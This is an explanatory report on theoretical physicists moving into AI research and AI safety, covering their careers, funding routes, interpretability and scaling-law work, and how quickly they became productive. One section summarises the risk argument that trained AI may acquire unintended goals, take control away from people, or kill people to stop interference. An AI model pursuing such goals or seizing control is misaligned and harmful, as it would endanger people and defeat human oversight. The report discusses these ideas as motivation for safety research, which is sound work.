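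### Going back to the university

Yin was the first of the visiting scientists known to leave. He had started in June, and 新浪网's *哈佛最年轻华人教授尹希Xi Yin，在加入OpenAI五个月后离职* (2026) reported that he announced on November 3 that it was his last day. He called his time there a wonderful journey and said he was leaving early to explore a new direction. He thanked Lupsasca for helping him settle into what he called his first corporate job, and Roberts for his support.

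Yin did not say where he was going after he resigned from OpenAI. The *Xi Yin* page on the Harvard physics department's website gives his title as Professor of Physics, and 量子位 found that the department still listed him after his resignation. The outlet thought he might only have been on academic leave. A social media user guessed that he would join Discovery Loop, an AI company co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, but nothing seems to confirm this. Woit wondered whether the phrase "first corporate job" meant that a second would follow.

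It is too early to know how many of the others will go back. Most of the AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' study who left universities for industry stayed there, but probably few of them had a professorship at Harvard or Stanford to return to. Craig's year at OpenAI should end by fall 2027.

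## Why did some choose AI safety, and how did they get in?

Physicists who went into AI safety did so partly because they thought advanced AI might do grave harm, and perhaps kill everyone, which other movers didn't need to believe. Several came across this argument through LessWrong, an online forum, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Some then lived on grants for a year or so before anyone hired them. In 2026 there are more organized ways in, but a short program still doesn't guarantee a job.

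### The argument about risk

The argument starts from the prediction that AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group with roots in effective altruism, argues in an older career guide that such systems could be misaligned, meaning they would pursue goals nobody wants them to have. In doing so, they might permanently take control away from people. The group estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to prevent this, so a capable newcomer could hope to make a difference.

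Lucius Bushnaq, a former particle physicist, thinks trained AIs are likely to end up with the wrong aims. Training selects a network that gets a good score, but that doesn't mean the network wants a good score. He compares this with people, whose brains probably learn in large part by predicting what they will see and hear next. Yet hardly anyone delights in successful predictions. People ended up loving Beethoven and van Gogh, which an engineer who knew only the training signal would never have guessed. Bushnaq thinks nobody has the mathematics to say what a trained network will want, so its goals would in effect be drawn at random from a vast range of possibilities. Few of those have anything to do with human welfare, and an AI with goals unrelated to it might kill people just to stop them from interfering.

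Language models, however, learn from human writing, so one could describe their training as practice in imitating people. Bushnaq answers that even a small error in copying human goals would produce something utterly inhuman, and that companies can't copy them precisely. His argument is much weaker if a rough copy is good enough, but nobody knows how rough a copy could safely be.

Jermyn, a former astrophysicist, puts it less starkly, writing on his website only that he expects AI to transform the world soon and wants to make sure this goes well.

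Books including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and cosmologist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) brought the argument to general readers, but the influence of the internet and friends is easier to trace. Mike, the physicist who left the Institute for Advanced Study, changed his mind because of a Twitter thread, and Anthropic's founders had been talking to each other about AI for years.

David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young theorist worried about AI risk in 2018 would therefore have had trouble finding a supervisor who shared the concern, and was more likely to find like-minded people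 online.

### From stars to neurons

Adam Jermyn finished a PhD in astronomy at Cambridge in 2018, then spent a year as a postdoc in Santa Barbara and three years on a fellowship at the Flatiron Institute in New York, where he wrote software for modeling how stars evolve and studied the turbulence inside them. After the fellowship ended in 2022, he became an independent safety researcher, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. It isn't clear who funded him then.

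In posts from the summer of 2022, he asked how to get useful and safe answers from a language model by carefully choosing what it has to predict. By the fall he was working on interpretability. A neuron, one of the simple units in a network, is easy to interpret if it responds to only one feature of the input, but many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes it hard to say what they do. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) looked for ways to get more neurons that respond to only one feature.

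They made up 512 artificial features, squeezed them into 64 numbers, and trained small networks to recover the originals. Each feature was present one time in 64, so an input contained eight of them on average. They gave every neuron a score,

*r* = (its largest response to any one feature) / (the sum of its responses to all features)

which equals 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature. Networks with 1,024 neurons all reached the same loss but contained very different numbers of single-feature neurons, depending on the step size η in training. With the largest step size, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron to themselves. The team could also steer training toward such solutions by giving each neuron a negative starting value, so that weak signals didn't set it off.

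A physicist would recognize this as a landscape with many equally deep valleys, where a system's starting point determines which valley it ends up in. The result applied to toy networks with known features, and the team couldn't explain how the networks with the most mixed neurons worked.

In February 2023 Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and others published a series of posts on predictive models. 80,000 Hours lists the series as Anthropic's work, so Jermyn was at least collaborating with people at the company by then. The Hertz Foundation's page *Adam Jermyn, PhD* now lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic. In March 2025 he posted the company's research on tracing the internal steps a Claude model takes to reach its answers.

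### Quarks, brains and beliefs

Bushnaq came to AI safety from simulating quarks. He co-wrote *First results on QCD+QED with C\* boundary conditions* (Bushnaq, Campos and colleagues, September 2022), which treats the strong force and electromagnetism together and lists him at Trinity College Dublin. He had already started working on safety that spring at AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams try a research project. He says the camp got him into the field.

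The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, then paid for more research. In May 2022 it gave $125,000 to Bushnaq and two others to study why neural networks develop modules, which are parts that do fairly separate jobs (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). If a network has modules, researchers can try to understand it one piece at a time. In January 2023 the fund gave $72,560 for two people to spend six months looking for a mathematical definition of a module. That is a rate of $72,560 a year per person, about what a new postdoc at the University of California earns now.

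Bushnaq then joined the interpretability team at Apollo Research, a safety organization, where he said about two years later that the work from the camp was still continuing. He is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In May 2026 he and his colleagues released work on splitting a language model's parameters into interpretable parts, which grew out of the question he started with.

Steven Byrnes took longer to get in and had a steady job to give up. He did a physics PhD at Berkeley and a postdoc at Harvard, mixing theory with experiments on lasers and solar cells. He then spent six years at Draper, a nonprofit engineering laboratory near Boston, working on projects ranging from atomic clocks to satellites. He became interested in AGI safety around 2018 or 2019 and blogged about it on LessWrong when he wasn't working or looking after his children.

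In March 2021 Byrnes began working on AI safety full-time, on a one-year grant. He thanked Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, and a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a randomly chosen winner decides where all the money goes. He asked what algorithms the human brain runs and what they imply for the safety of an AI that works similarly. Since about 2022 he has worked at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California.

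In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes describes most of the brain as a learning system that starts out nearly blank. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn rewards and reflexes, such as pleasure in eating when hungry. If programmers build an AI on the same plan, they will have to write its reward function themselves. Byrnes wants to learn how human rewards produce compassion, so that programmers have something better to write than "maximize the bank balance". His whole research program depends on someone building such an AI. He expects language models to level off before they become very dangerous, but he concedes that he might be wrong and doesn't try to talk other safety researchers out of working on them.

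Paul Riechers stayed closest to the physics he already knew. According to a MATS profile, he did a PhD in theoretical physics at the University of California, Davis, and spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. He specialized in the limits of prediction, or how much an observer has to remember about the past to forecast the future. He and the neuroscientist Adam Shai founded Simplex, which has a grant from Astera. It is unclear how he supported himself before that grant.

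Simplex studies what Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, calls belief-state geometries. Suppose that a hidden machine is either in state A, where it prints a 1 with probability 0.9, or in state B, where it does so with probability 0.5. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should update to

*P*(A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Each new symbol updates this belief. With more hidden states, the possible beliefs form a shape that a theorist can calculate in advance. Simplex looks for the same shape in the activity of a trained network. If it is there, the theory has correctly predicted part of the network's internal structure.

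Cosmologists have moved into AI safety too. Stefan Heimersheim did a Cambridge PhD on the radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe. According to FAR.AI's page *Stefan Heimersheim*, he worked on interpretability at Apollo, then joined FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, and is now at Google DeepMind.

Physicists who tried safety research and gave it up are much harder to find, perhaps partly because someone whose six-month grant led to nothing has little reason to mention it on a website. The nearest case may be Stanislav Fort, a physicist and former Google AI resident who worked on Claude in Anthropic's alignment team and later left. Fort also led the language-model group at Stability AI, which was at least partly capabilities work. But he lists safety and interpretability among his topics at Google DeepMind too, so he left a safety team rather than the subject.

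### Ways in as of 2026

Most people begin with self-study. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to learn Python, build a few small neural networks and read about safety. It warns against spending hundreds of hours on theory before finding out what a job requires. Theoretical physicists can skip studying the mathematics. According to 80,000 Hours, exceptionally talented people have moved in from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others may need several years.

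Grants pay for the time needed to enter the field. The best public figures are a few years old and come from Bergal and colleagues' report on the Long-Term Future Fund. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the fund made 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000 each, and accepted 37% of applications. But applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while the money available fell. Under the stricter standard the fund adopted at the end of 2022, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

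In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, an evaluator believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent interpretability researchers the fund had supported. We can't tell from the report how physicists fared, because it doesn't identify the grant recipients' disciplines and many of them are anonymous.

MATS, the best-known mentored program, pairs newcomers with established researchers. It began with a handful of mentors, including Hubinger, Barnes and the independent researcher John Wentworth, and had 15 by 2023. Applications have since grown about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Bushnaq thinks a shortage of experienced mentors keeps programs like MATS far too small for the number of people who want to enter. He has donated to AI Safety Camp partly because it can run without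 experienced mentors. He thought four of the six people on his team at Apollo had been through the camp, which is good evidence that it attracted able people, though they might have found another way in.

Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, recruits from fields that study complex systems, so it is a natural choice for physicists. It runs the first three programs below on its own and the residency with Iliad, a group that works on the mathematics of alignment. Its *Connecting scientists* and *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* give the terms of these programs, and ICT Frame's *Anthropic Launches 2026 Fellows Program* (2026) gives those of Anthropic's.

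| Program | Aimed at | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Summer fellowship, London | Researchers from the sciences of complex systems | $4,000 a month for three months, plus help with housing |
| Winter fellowship, Cape Town | PhD and postdoctoral researchers | $3,000 a month, plus accommodation and a return flight |
| Affiliate program | Established researchers | $6,000–$10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months |
| Residency, London | PhDs and postdocs in mathematics, physics or computer science | $6,000–$15,000 for six weeks |
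| Anthropic Fellows | Technical people, no PhD required | About $15,400 a month for four months |

A first-year postdoc at the University of California earns just under $6,000 a month, so either of the two fellowships would mean a pay cut, not counting the free or subsidized housing. Anthropic pays more than twice as much as the university. Each fellowship takes about 20 people. One of them has had over 73 alumni since 2022, who went into government, safety labs, universities and independent research, but there doesn't seem to be a published count of the physicists among them. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* says the aim is for participants to win philanthropic funding, so a postdoc who quits to attend has to start applying for money again within six weeks.

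The other option is to apply directly for a job at a frontier lab, the UK's AI Security Institute or a nonprofit, most of which pay more than a postdoc. A theorist with no public work on AI would probably struggle to get such a job, which is why so many start with a grant or fellowship.

### Wentworth's case for recruiting physicists

Wentworth has argued that the field should look for people like these instead of waiting for them to turn up. He compares most safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he explains this mainly by selection. A researcher who spends a few months on a hard problem may correctly see that she is getting nowhere and move into policy. Another who spends those months on an easy problem gets visible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though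 nobody can easily measure whether his work makes catastrophe less likely. After a few years, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems.

Wentworth also says that newcomers who glimpse a really hard problem see no way to start on it, and turn to something easier almost without noticing. He says physicists tend not to do this, because they can see ways to start once they understand the problem. He puts the skill needed at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, and thinks hardly any other technical doctorate, including one in machine learning, gives people as much general technical ability.

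Wentworth values physics postdocs mainly for their knowledge of applied mathematics, which often lets them see that a new problem resembles an old one and use the same tools. Riechers did this when he applied a theory of prediction to language models. Wentworth isn't asking for the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself, and he later clarified that he wasn't mainly talking about raw intelligence either. He thinks people could learn the same material alone, though most lose motivation. He blames the shortage of people with this knowledge on effective altruism's student clubs, which he thinks have been the main source of recruits, and he would like physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

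### What others made of it

One of the post's claims seems to be wrong, at least for MATS. Someone speaking for the program replied under the post that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates, and that around half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups came last among the six main sources of applicants.

Other critics doubted that the hard parts of AI safety are hard in the same way as physics. One thought they require the ability to invent new concepts and, above all, a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity. A physics PhD might select for this, but postdocs who have to apply for a new job every two years get little chance to practice it.

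Researchers also disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Each senior theorist has a different list, so even a brilliant physicist could spend five years on a problem that turns out not to matter. Purely theoretical work on alignment gives few signs of whether it is going in the right direction. Shunyu Yao had the same complaint about fundamental physics, and a theorist who left physics because nobody could test the ideas might not want to work on untestable ideas again.

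Easy problems can also turn out to be important. A commenter pointed out that Kaplan and McCandlish's scaling-law paper went almost unnoticed at first, and that many academics looked down on simply making models bigger. A reviewer of the post thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly choosing problems on which people can make progress. Wentworth made a large exception for interpretability, which he said might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it appears to have. Most of the physicists described here went into interpretability, so his criticism applies less to them than to the field as a whole.

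His point about incentives holds up better. Even the reviewer who disliked most of the post agreed that people at the labs have incentives to believe that alignment is easy. Six-month grants also favor researchers who have something to show after five months. If the best work shows no results for years, funders have no good way to tell it from work that will never produce any, and bringing in more physicists wouldn't change that.

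A physics PhD student who worked on field theory asked under the post how to find out whether they had anything to contribute, since MATS seemed likely to lead to streetlight research. One person advised them to avoid such programs and think the problem through from scratch, perhaps on $30,000 a year. Others replied that MATS would put them among people who could criticize their ideas, and that they could always drop the project afterward. Joining MATS looks safer for most people, if only because the alternative needs a funder willing to pay for thinking with no visible results.

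### Safety work inside the labs

Jermyn and Heimersheim ended up at companies that build frontier models, and many people in AI safety think this is a mistake. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, records the criticism that the movement supported the leading AGI companies and so helped start a race between them. It doesn't claim a representative sample, and it includes nobody from MIRI, an older institute that has been especially pessimistic, so the criticism may be more common than the interviews suggest.

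The case for working inside an AI company is mostly about access. Outsiders can't examine Claude's parameters, so research like Jermyn's on how it reaches its answers has to happen at Anthropic or with its permission. A safety method is also useless unless the companies adopt it, and employees can more easily make that happen. 80,000 Hours recommends the leading labs as places to learn, but warns that working at one carries some risk of doing harm. Experienced people continue to join. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains his move in November 2025 from a major funder of safety research to a job helping to design Claude's character.

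A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that safety researchers work at a rate *s* and that dangerous AI arrives after a time *T*, so they finish an amount of work *sT* before then. Someone who joins a lab raises *s* by a fraction *a* and shortens *T* by a fraction *b*. The total becomes

*sT* (1 + *a*)(1 − *b*)

which is an improvement if *a* is larger than about *b*. In a field of 300, one average newcomer adds a third of a percent to *s*. If dangerous AI is ten years away, joining a lab helps unless it brings that date forward by more than 12 days. Hardly any single researcher could do that, so on these numbers the move looks good. But the field is larger now, which makes *a* smaller, and the same person might do nearly as much for safety at a nonprofit without shortening *T* at all.

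Some work done for safety has also shortened *T* by far more than 12 days. The scaling laws came from Dario Amodei's safety team at OpenAI, but every company learned from them that a bigger model would be better. Other researchers would probably have found the trends before long, but this is the clearest example of physicists in safety speeding up what they were worried about.

Bushnaq has raised a related problem with plans to build better AI assistants for safety research. If the assistants double the speed of both safety and capabilities research, *s* doubles and the time left, *T*, halves. Researchers then do the same total amount of safety work, but everyone else has half as long to react.

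Wentworth's objection is more about the companies than the people in them. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race and meets two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out racing and one whose views might just permit it. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that supports racing even more. This could happen even if all the researchers it hired were sincere.

Byrnes deals with the problem by choosing his topics. He avoids explaining in public what he thinks language models lack, because a correct explanation would help people trying to build AGI and a wrong one would be useless. He concentrates on the parts of the brain that matter for an AI's motives but that nobody would need to understand to build one.

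## How quickly did physicists become productive in AI?

The theorists whose careers are easiest to trace became productive quickly. Most had published a paper or contributed to a model within a year of starting, and several did so within five months. Producing a result that many others used took from a few months to several years. But these are mostly people who succeeded. In the one group that allows a rough comparison, newcomers from other fields published about as soon as the physicist did. Large studies of researchers who change subject mostly find that the change puts them at some disadvantage.

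### Three measures of speed

Time to first output is the period from the start of full-time AI work to the first public paper or contribution to a model. It is the easiest interval to measure, but a first paper may be unimportant or mostly the work of an experienced coauthor.

How long someone takes to produce a result that others build on is a better test of whether they have learned the field. It is harder to measure, because a good paper can go unnoticed for years and a famous coauthor can get a mediocre one noticed at once.

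How long physicists took to start leading projects, meaning directing other people's work, is seldom public. Leading a project also needn't be the last milestone they reach. Guy Gur-Ari led a team at Google from the beginning, because he and his friends had proposed it. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on AI for two or three years when they cofounded Anthropic. Yasaman Bahri and Lee were helping to organize a workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, two years after they arrived at Google, though that indicates standing in the field rather than running a project.

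| Person | Started AI work | First output | Result that others used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Schoenholz | June 2016 | November 2016 (5 months) | The same paper |
| Yasaman Bahri | July 2017 | November 2017 (4 months) | The same paper |
| Jaehoon Lee | July 2017 | November 2017 (4 months) | The same paper |
| Guy Gur-Ari | About 2018 | December 2018 (probably under a year) | Minerva, 2022 (about 4 years) |
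| Sam McCandlish | 2018 | December 2018 (under a year) | Scaling laws, January 2020 (1 to 2 years) |
| Jared Kaplan | Early 2018, part-time | December 2018 (under a year) | Scaling laws, January 2020 (2 years) |
| Adam Jermyn | 2022 | Summer 2022 (a few months at most) | Features of a language model, October 2023 (over a year) |
| Shunyu Yao | October 2024 | February 2025 (under 5 months) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with many others |
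| Lucius Bushnaq | Spring 2022 | Unclear | Too early to say; main result May 2026 (4 years) |
| Steven Byrnes | 2018 or 2019, in spare time | Blog posts, before going full-time in March 2021 | Hard to judge |
| Surya Ganguli | Left string theory by 2004 | 2016 at the latest (12 years) | The same work |

The dates are for the first public version of each paper, because journal publication dates would make everyone look slower. For example, the paper in which Lee, Bahri, Kaplan and others tried to explain the scaling laws came out in 2021, but Lee didn't announce that it was "(finally) published" until June 2024.

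The shortest intervals are also partly due to the timing of conference deadlines. Google's residents arrived in June or July, and ICLR, another leading conference, took submissions in the fall. Dean and Phillips list 14 submissions to ICLR from the first class of residents, including Schoenholz's. If the deadline had been in March, his time to first output might well have been nine months, even if he had learned just as fast.

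Ganguli took the longest. Stanford HAI's *Surya Ganguli* describes a PhD in string theory followed by a postdoc in theoretical neuroscience, which Ganguli says lasted more than seven years. He didn't begin visiting Google Brain, one day a week, until 2017. He probably wasn't trying to get into AI for most of that time, so the 12 years reflect a roundabout route more than slow learning. Byrnes had a full-time physics job until 2021 and worked on AI safety in his spare time. Bushnaq may have taken four years simply because he picked a hard question.

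### How deep can a network be?

Schoenholz's first paper, *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016), is an example of what a condensed-matter theorist could do in five months. It examines how many layers a network can have before training stops working.

A network's parameters are random numbers before training starts. Suppose someone feeds two different pictures into such a network. If the two signals become more alike in every layer, the last layers eventually contain no information about which picture went in, so the network can't be trained to distinguish them. If small differences grow instead, two nearly identical pictures end up producing unrelated signals.

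To find out which happens, the team used mean-field theory, which physicists developed for magnets. Instead of following the pull of every neighboring atom, one replaces them all with an average. In a wide network, each neuron adds up a great many random contributions, so the total follows a bell curve, and a theorist only has to keep track of how wide the curve is and how strongly the two signals are correlated. When the signals are nearly the same, each layer multiplies the remaining gap between them by a number χ, which depends on how widely the random parameters are spread. If χ is less than 1, then after *l* layers

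gap ∝ χ^*l* = e^(−*l*/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ

The information survives for roughly ξ layers, which is about 9.5 when χ = 0.9 and nearly 100 when χ = 0.99. At χ = 1, which the paper calls the edge of chaos, ξ becomes infinite.

The same number, χ, controls training. The computer works out how to adjust the early layers by passing the slope of the loss backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies the average squared slope by χ. If χ is 0.9, only 0.5% of the average squared slope is left after 50 layers. If χ is above 1, it grows exponentially with the number of layers. Engineers had known about vanishing and exploding slopes since the 1990s, and the theory gave a formula for when to expect each.

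Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of many depths on handwritten digits and small photographs. The networks learned when their depth wasn't much greater than ξ and failed when it was. The theory also predicted that dropout, a common technique that switches off neurons at random during training, would destroy the edge of chaos and so limit how deep a trainable network could be.

This was a prediction that could have failed. Schoenholz built on a paper from earlier in 2016 that had already worked out the mean-field description and found the transition between order and chaos. Ganguli and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Google co-wrote both papers. Schoenholz and Justin Gilmer, a fellow resident, added the depth scales, dropout, the theory of the slopes and the test. That is a lot for five months, but much more plausible than inventing the whole approach in that time.

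Others soon extended the work. A team that included Bahri and Schoenholz built on it to develop a recipe for training plain image networks with 10,000 layers, which *The role of a layer in deep neural networks* (2019) cites. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) gives a more precise rule for the greatest trainable depth with dropout. But the practical problem mostly went away because engineers had already found two other ways to keep signals stable in deep networks: shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer, and rescaling of the signals between layers. Large language models use both, so few people who train them need to calculate ξ.

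The 2017 residents' first paper, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), built on a result known since the 1990s, that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer behaves like a Gaussian process. Lee, Bahri and their coauthors extended this to many layers, which let researchers calculate an infinitely wide network's predictions without training it. Another group reached a similar result at around the same time. In 2019 Lee, Bahri, Schoenholz and others showed that very wide networks behave almost like linear models throughout training. This made them much easier to analyze, but it also exposed a limit of the approach, because real networks learn new ways to represent their data and linear models don't.

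### What became of the scaling laws

Besides the formula for model size, with its exponent of 0.076, Kaplan and McCandlish's scaling-law paper of January 2020 had two more. The loss also fell as a power of the number of tokens *D* that a model trained on and of the amount of computing *C*:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*₀/*D*)^0.095

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

Each trend holds when nothing else is in short supply. Doubling the training text lowers the loss by about 6%, and using ten times as much computing power lowers it by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which is rare even in physics.

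A team at Baidu had noticed such trends before Kaplan and McCandlish, reporting in 2017 that errors fell as a power of the amount of data in several kinds of task. The 2020 paper was more systematic, and it concluded that the best model size grew roughly as *C*^0.73, where *C* is the amount of computing. By that rule, a lab with ten times as much computing should make its model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 followed this pattern and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

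That conclusion was wrong. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of 3.2 when computing increases tenfold. Their results imply about 20 tokens per parameter, so GPT-3 should have been trained on around 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as it was. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model this way, and it beat their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, which had used about the same computing. Companies now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

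Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to details of the 2020 experiments, such as how the team had counted small models' parameters and compute and how it had tuned their training. The power laws held up, as did the idea of measuring trends on small models before training a big one. Several of the coauthors were experienced machine-learning researchers, so inexperience can't fully explain the mistakes, though one could see it as typical of theorists to find the right simple law but get experimental details wrong.

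### Jermyn's neurons

Jermyn published his first posts after only a few months of full-time safety work. By late 2022, he and two coauthors had published their experiment on toy networks, in which they got almost every artificial feature to have its own neuron. He may have had some experience in machine learning before then, since the Hertz Foundation lists it among the subjects he has published on, though it gives no dates.

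The experiment was well designed for a newcomer. It was small enough to need little compute, and because the team had invented the features, they could check exactly which neuron responded to which feature. Its weakness was that the toy networks had two neurons for every feature, which would be hard to maintain at scale. A language model probably has to track far more features than it has neurons, so it can't give each one its own.

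Anthropic's researchers came to think that redesigning networks in this way wouldn't be enough. In October 2023 a team that included Jermyn instead left a small language model unchanged and trained a second network to break down the model's activity into features, only a few of which were active at a time. They got more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and many were easy to interpret. In 2024 the company did the same with one of its commercial models and extracted millions of features.

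Many other groups took up the method, so October 2023 is a reasonable date for Jermyn's first widely used result, although he was one of a large team. But in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers cut back their work on the method after simpler techniques did better on some practical tasks. The question Jermyn started with in 2022 is therefore still open, and his first answer is mainly of historical interest.

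### Yao's five months

Yao's case is the fastest of the recent ones and the hardest to judge. He joined Anthropic on October 1, 2024, just as research began for what became Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. He lists his work on coding and tool use among the research that went into the model. He worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

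Shunyu Yao had very little time to prepare. *Shunyu Yao CV* lists one month as a postdoc at Berkeley after a PhD thesis on quantum chaos and quantum gravity. Anthropic took him on as a resident and made him a research scientist in March 2025. By the end of September he was a senior staff research scientist on Google DeepMind's core Gemini team.

Outsiders can't work out from any paper what Yao contributed to the model. The release date doesn't help either, since anybody who joined the project on October 1 would have the same interval between joining and release, whatever they contributed. The better evidence is that Anthropic kept him after the residency and a competitor then hired him at a senior level. People who could see his work, or at least interview him about it, evidently thought he was good.

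### What helped, and what they had to learn

Mathematics helped physicists most when the problem already resembled physics. Condensed-matter theorists learn mean-field theory as part of their standard training, so Schoenholz could use it almost immediately. But such problems are a small part of AI. The scaling laws, for example, required little more mathematics than fitting straight lines on logarithmic graphs. 80,000 Hours advises people entering AI safety that learning the mathematics of deep learning is generally much less important than learning programming and practical machine learning.

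Experience with numerical computing probably transfers more widely. Someone who has simulated quarks on a supercomputer knows how to run a job for days, save its progress, and tell whether it is converging or going wrong. Training a large network requires the same skills, which a string theorist who has worked only with pen and paper has to learn.

Experienced colleagues also helped a great deal. Schoenholz worked with Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, Kaplan and McCandlish worked with OpenAI's engineers, and Jermyn worked with Evan Hubinger, who was already well known in AI safety. A good colleague can steer a newcomer to an open, manageable problem that might otherwise take a year to find. Physicists who switch subfields within physics also usually write their first paper with someone who already knows the subject.

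The field was also young. The mean-field description of deep networks was only a few months old when Schoenholz began to extend it, so he had hardly any literature to catch up on, whereas someone who moves into string theory has to absorb about 50 years of it first.

Software engineering was the most obvious gap for many newcomers. Melody Guan, a resident who came from statistics, physics and chemistry, told Metz and Liu that the year had been her "first exposure to both deep learning and serious programming". She then enrolled in Stanford's computer science program instead of the statistics PhD she had planned. Raffel thought that for people new to machine learning, the residency resembled the first year of a PhD, while for those with experience it resembled a later year. By that comparison, a theorist who had finished a doctorate and a postdoc might be starting again at the level of a first-year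 PhD student.

Theoretical physicists also had to learn to run experiments. A theorist can check a derivation line by line, but a small improvement in a trained network may be due to luck or to tuning the new method more carefully than the old one. The corrections to the scaling laws show how much results can depend on such choices.

In product teams, people also have to learn a different way of working. One former gauge theorist, who left physics in 2014 and moved into applied machine learning after two years at a bank, found that their detailed knowledge of physics was useless there but their general mathematical ability transferred completely. They took about 18 months to learn to explain a result in a few sentences to people who didn't want the derivation, and felt like an outsider for about two years. The theorist advises other physicists to say in job interviews that they can absorb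 a new mathematical subject in three months and be productive in six. This may be true of some physicists, but it is advice on presenting themselves rather than a finding.

### Do physicists learn unusually fast?

The first class of Google Brain residents is the nearest thing to a test, since they all started in the same month with the same computers and mentors. Dean and Phillips published a list of the 21 papers the class had submitted in its first seven months, which names at least 16 of the 27 residents. Schoenholz was therefore not unusual in having submitted a paper by then. Akosua Busia, who had just finished a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science, had submitted one too.

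People who weren't physicists also produced results that others build on, the second measure. Azalia Mirhoseini, an engineer by training, co-wrote a paper on mixtures of experts, which are networks that use only part of themselves to process each word. Many of the largest language models now use some version of this design. Barret Zoph helped start research on programs that design neural networks. This work had far more effect on AI products than the theory of signal propagation did.

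This comparison is rough because Dean and Phillips don't say how many residents were physicists, and the residents missing from the list may have been working on slower projects. Still, it suggests that five months was a normal time to first output for a talented person at Google Brain, whatever their degree.

Google had also chosen these people carefully, and called the first class "a select group". If a company picks the best few physicists and computer scientists from many applicants, both groups will learn quickly, and their progress will be weak evidence about the average member of either profession.

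Several of the physicists had started working on machine learning before their official start date. Schoenholz co-wrote *Identifying structural flow defects in disordered solids using machine learning methods* (2014) nearly two years before the residency. *Deep Information Propagation* came five months after the residency began, but 26 months after that earlier paper. Bahri gave a seminar talk at Google 15 months before her first paper in the field, and Lee already had his study group. The table omits these months of preparation because nobody recorded them properly.

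Survivorship bias could be a bigger problem than any of these. Suppose 100 theorists try to move into AI. Twenty publish within six months and get jobs, and the other 80 give up after a year without producing anything. A table of traceable careers would include only the 20, so it would show a typical time to first output of less than six months. The real failure rate may be much lower than 80%, but we can't estimate it from the careers in the table.

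80,000 Hours writes that some very able people have switched to AI safety in under a year. This is career advice based on people it has come across, and it gives no number or failure rate. The remark also describes how soon they entered the field rather than how soon they did useful work there.

Nobody seems to have compared physicists with computer scientists of similar ability who started at the same time. Google could probably have done this for its residents, using their application scores, degrees and later publications. A fair study would need to include the people who left without publishing.

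### What happens to researchers who change subject

Studies of researchers in general avoid some of these problems because they cover far more people. The best known, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, Nature, 2025), examined millions of papers and patents. It measured how far each paper pivoted by comparing the journals it cited with those the same author had cited in recent years. Papers closest to the author's earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year about 7% of the time, compared with only about 2% for those furthest from it.

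Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed or pulled researchers into new subjects, which suggests that it does not arise only because people pivot when their old research is going badly. It seems to arise partly because researchers leave behind their expertise, reputation and contacts. A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), wanted more attention to the benefits of pivoting and to when they arrive, and questioned measuring the distance of a pivot by journals rather than fields.

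The scaling-law paper attracted little attention at first, so an early citation count would have made Kaplan's move look like a mistake. Hill and colleagues' result is an average over all of science, so it may not hold for physicists who moved into deep learning. A physicist who made that move in 2016 entered a field about to grow enormously, where even a mediocre paper might have picked up more citations than a good one on black holes.

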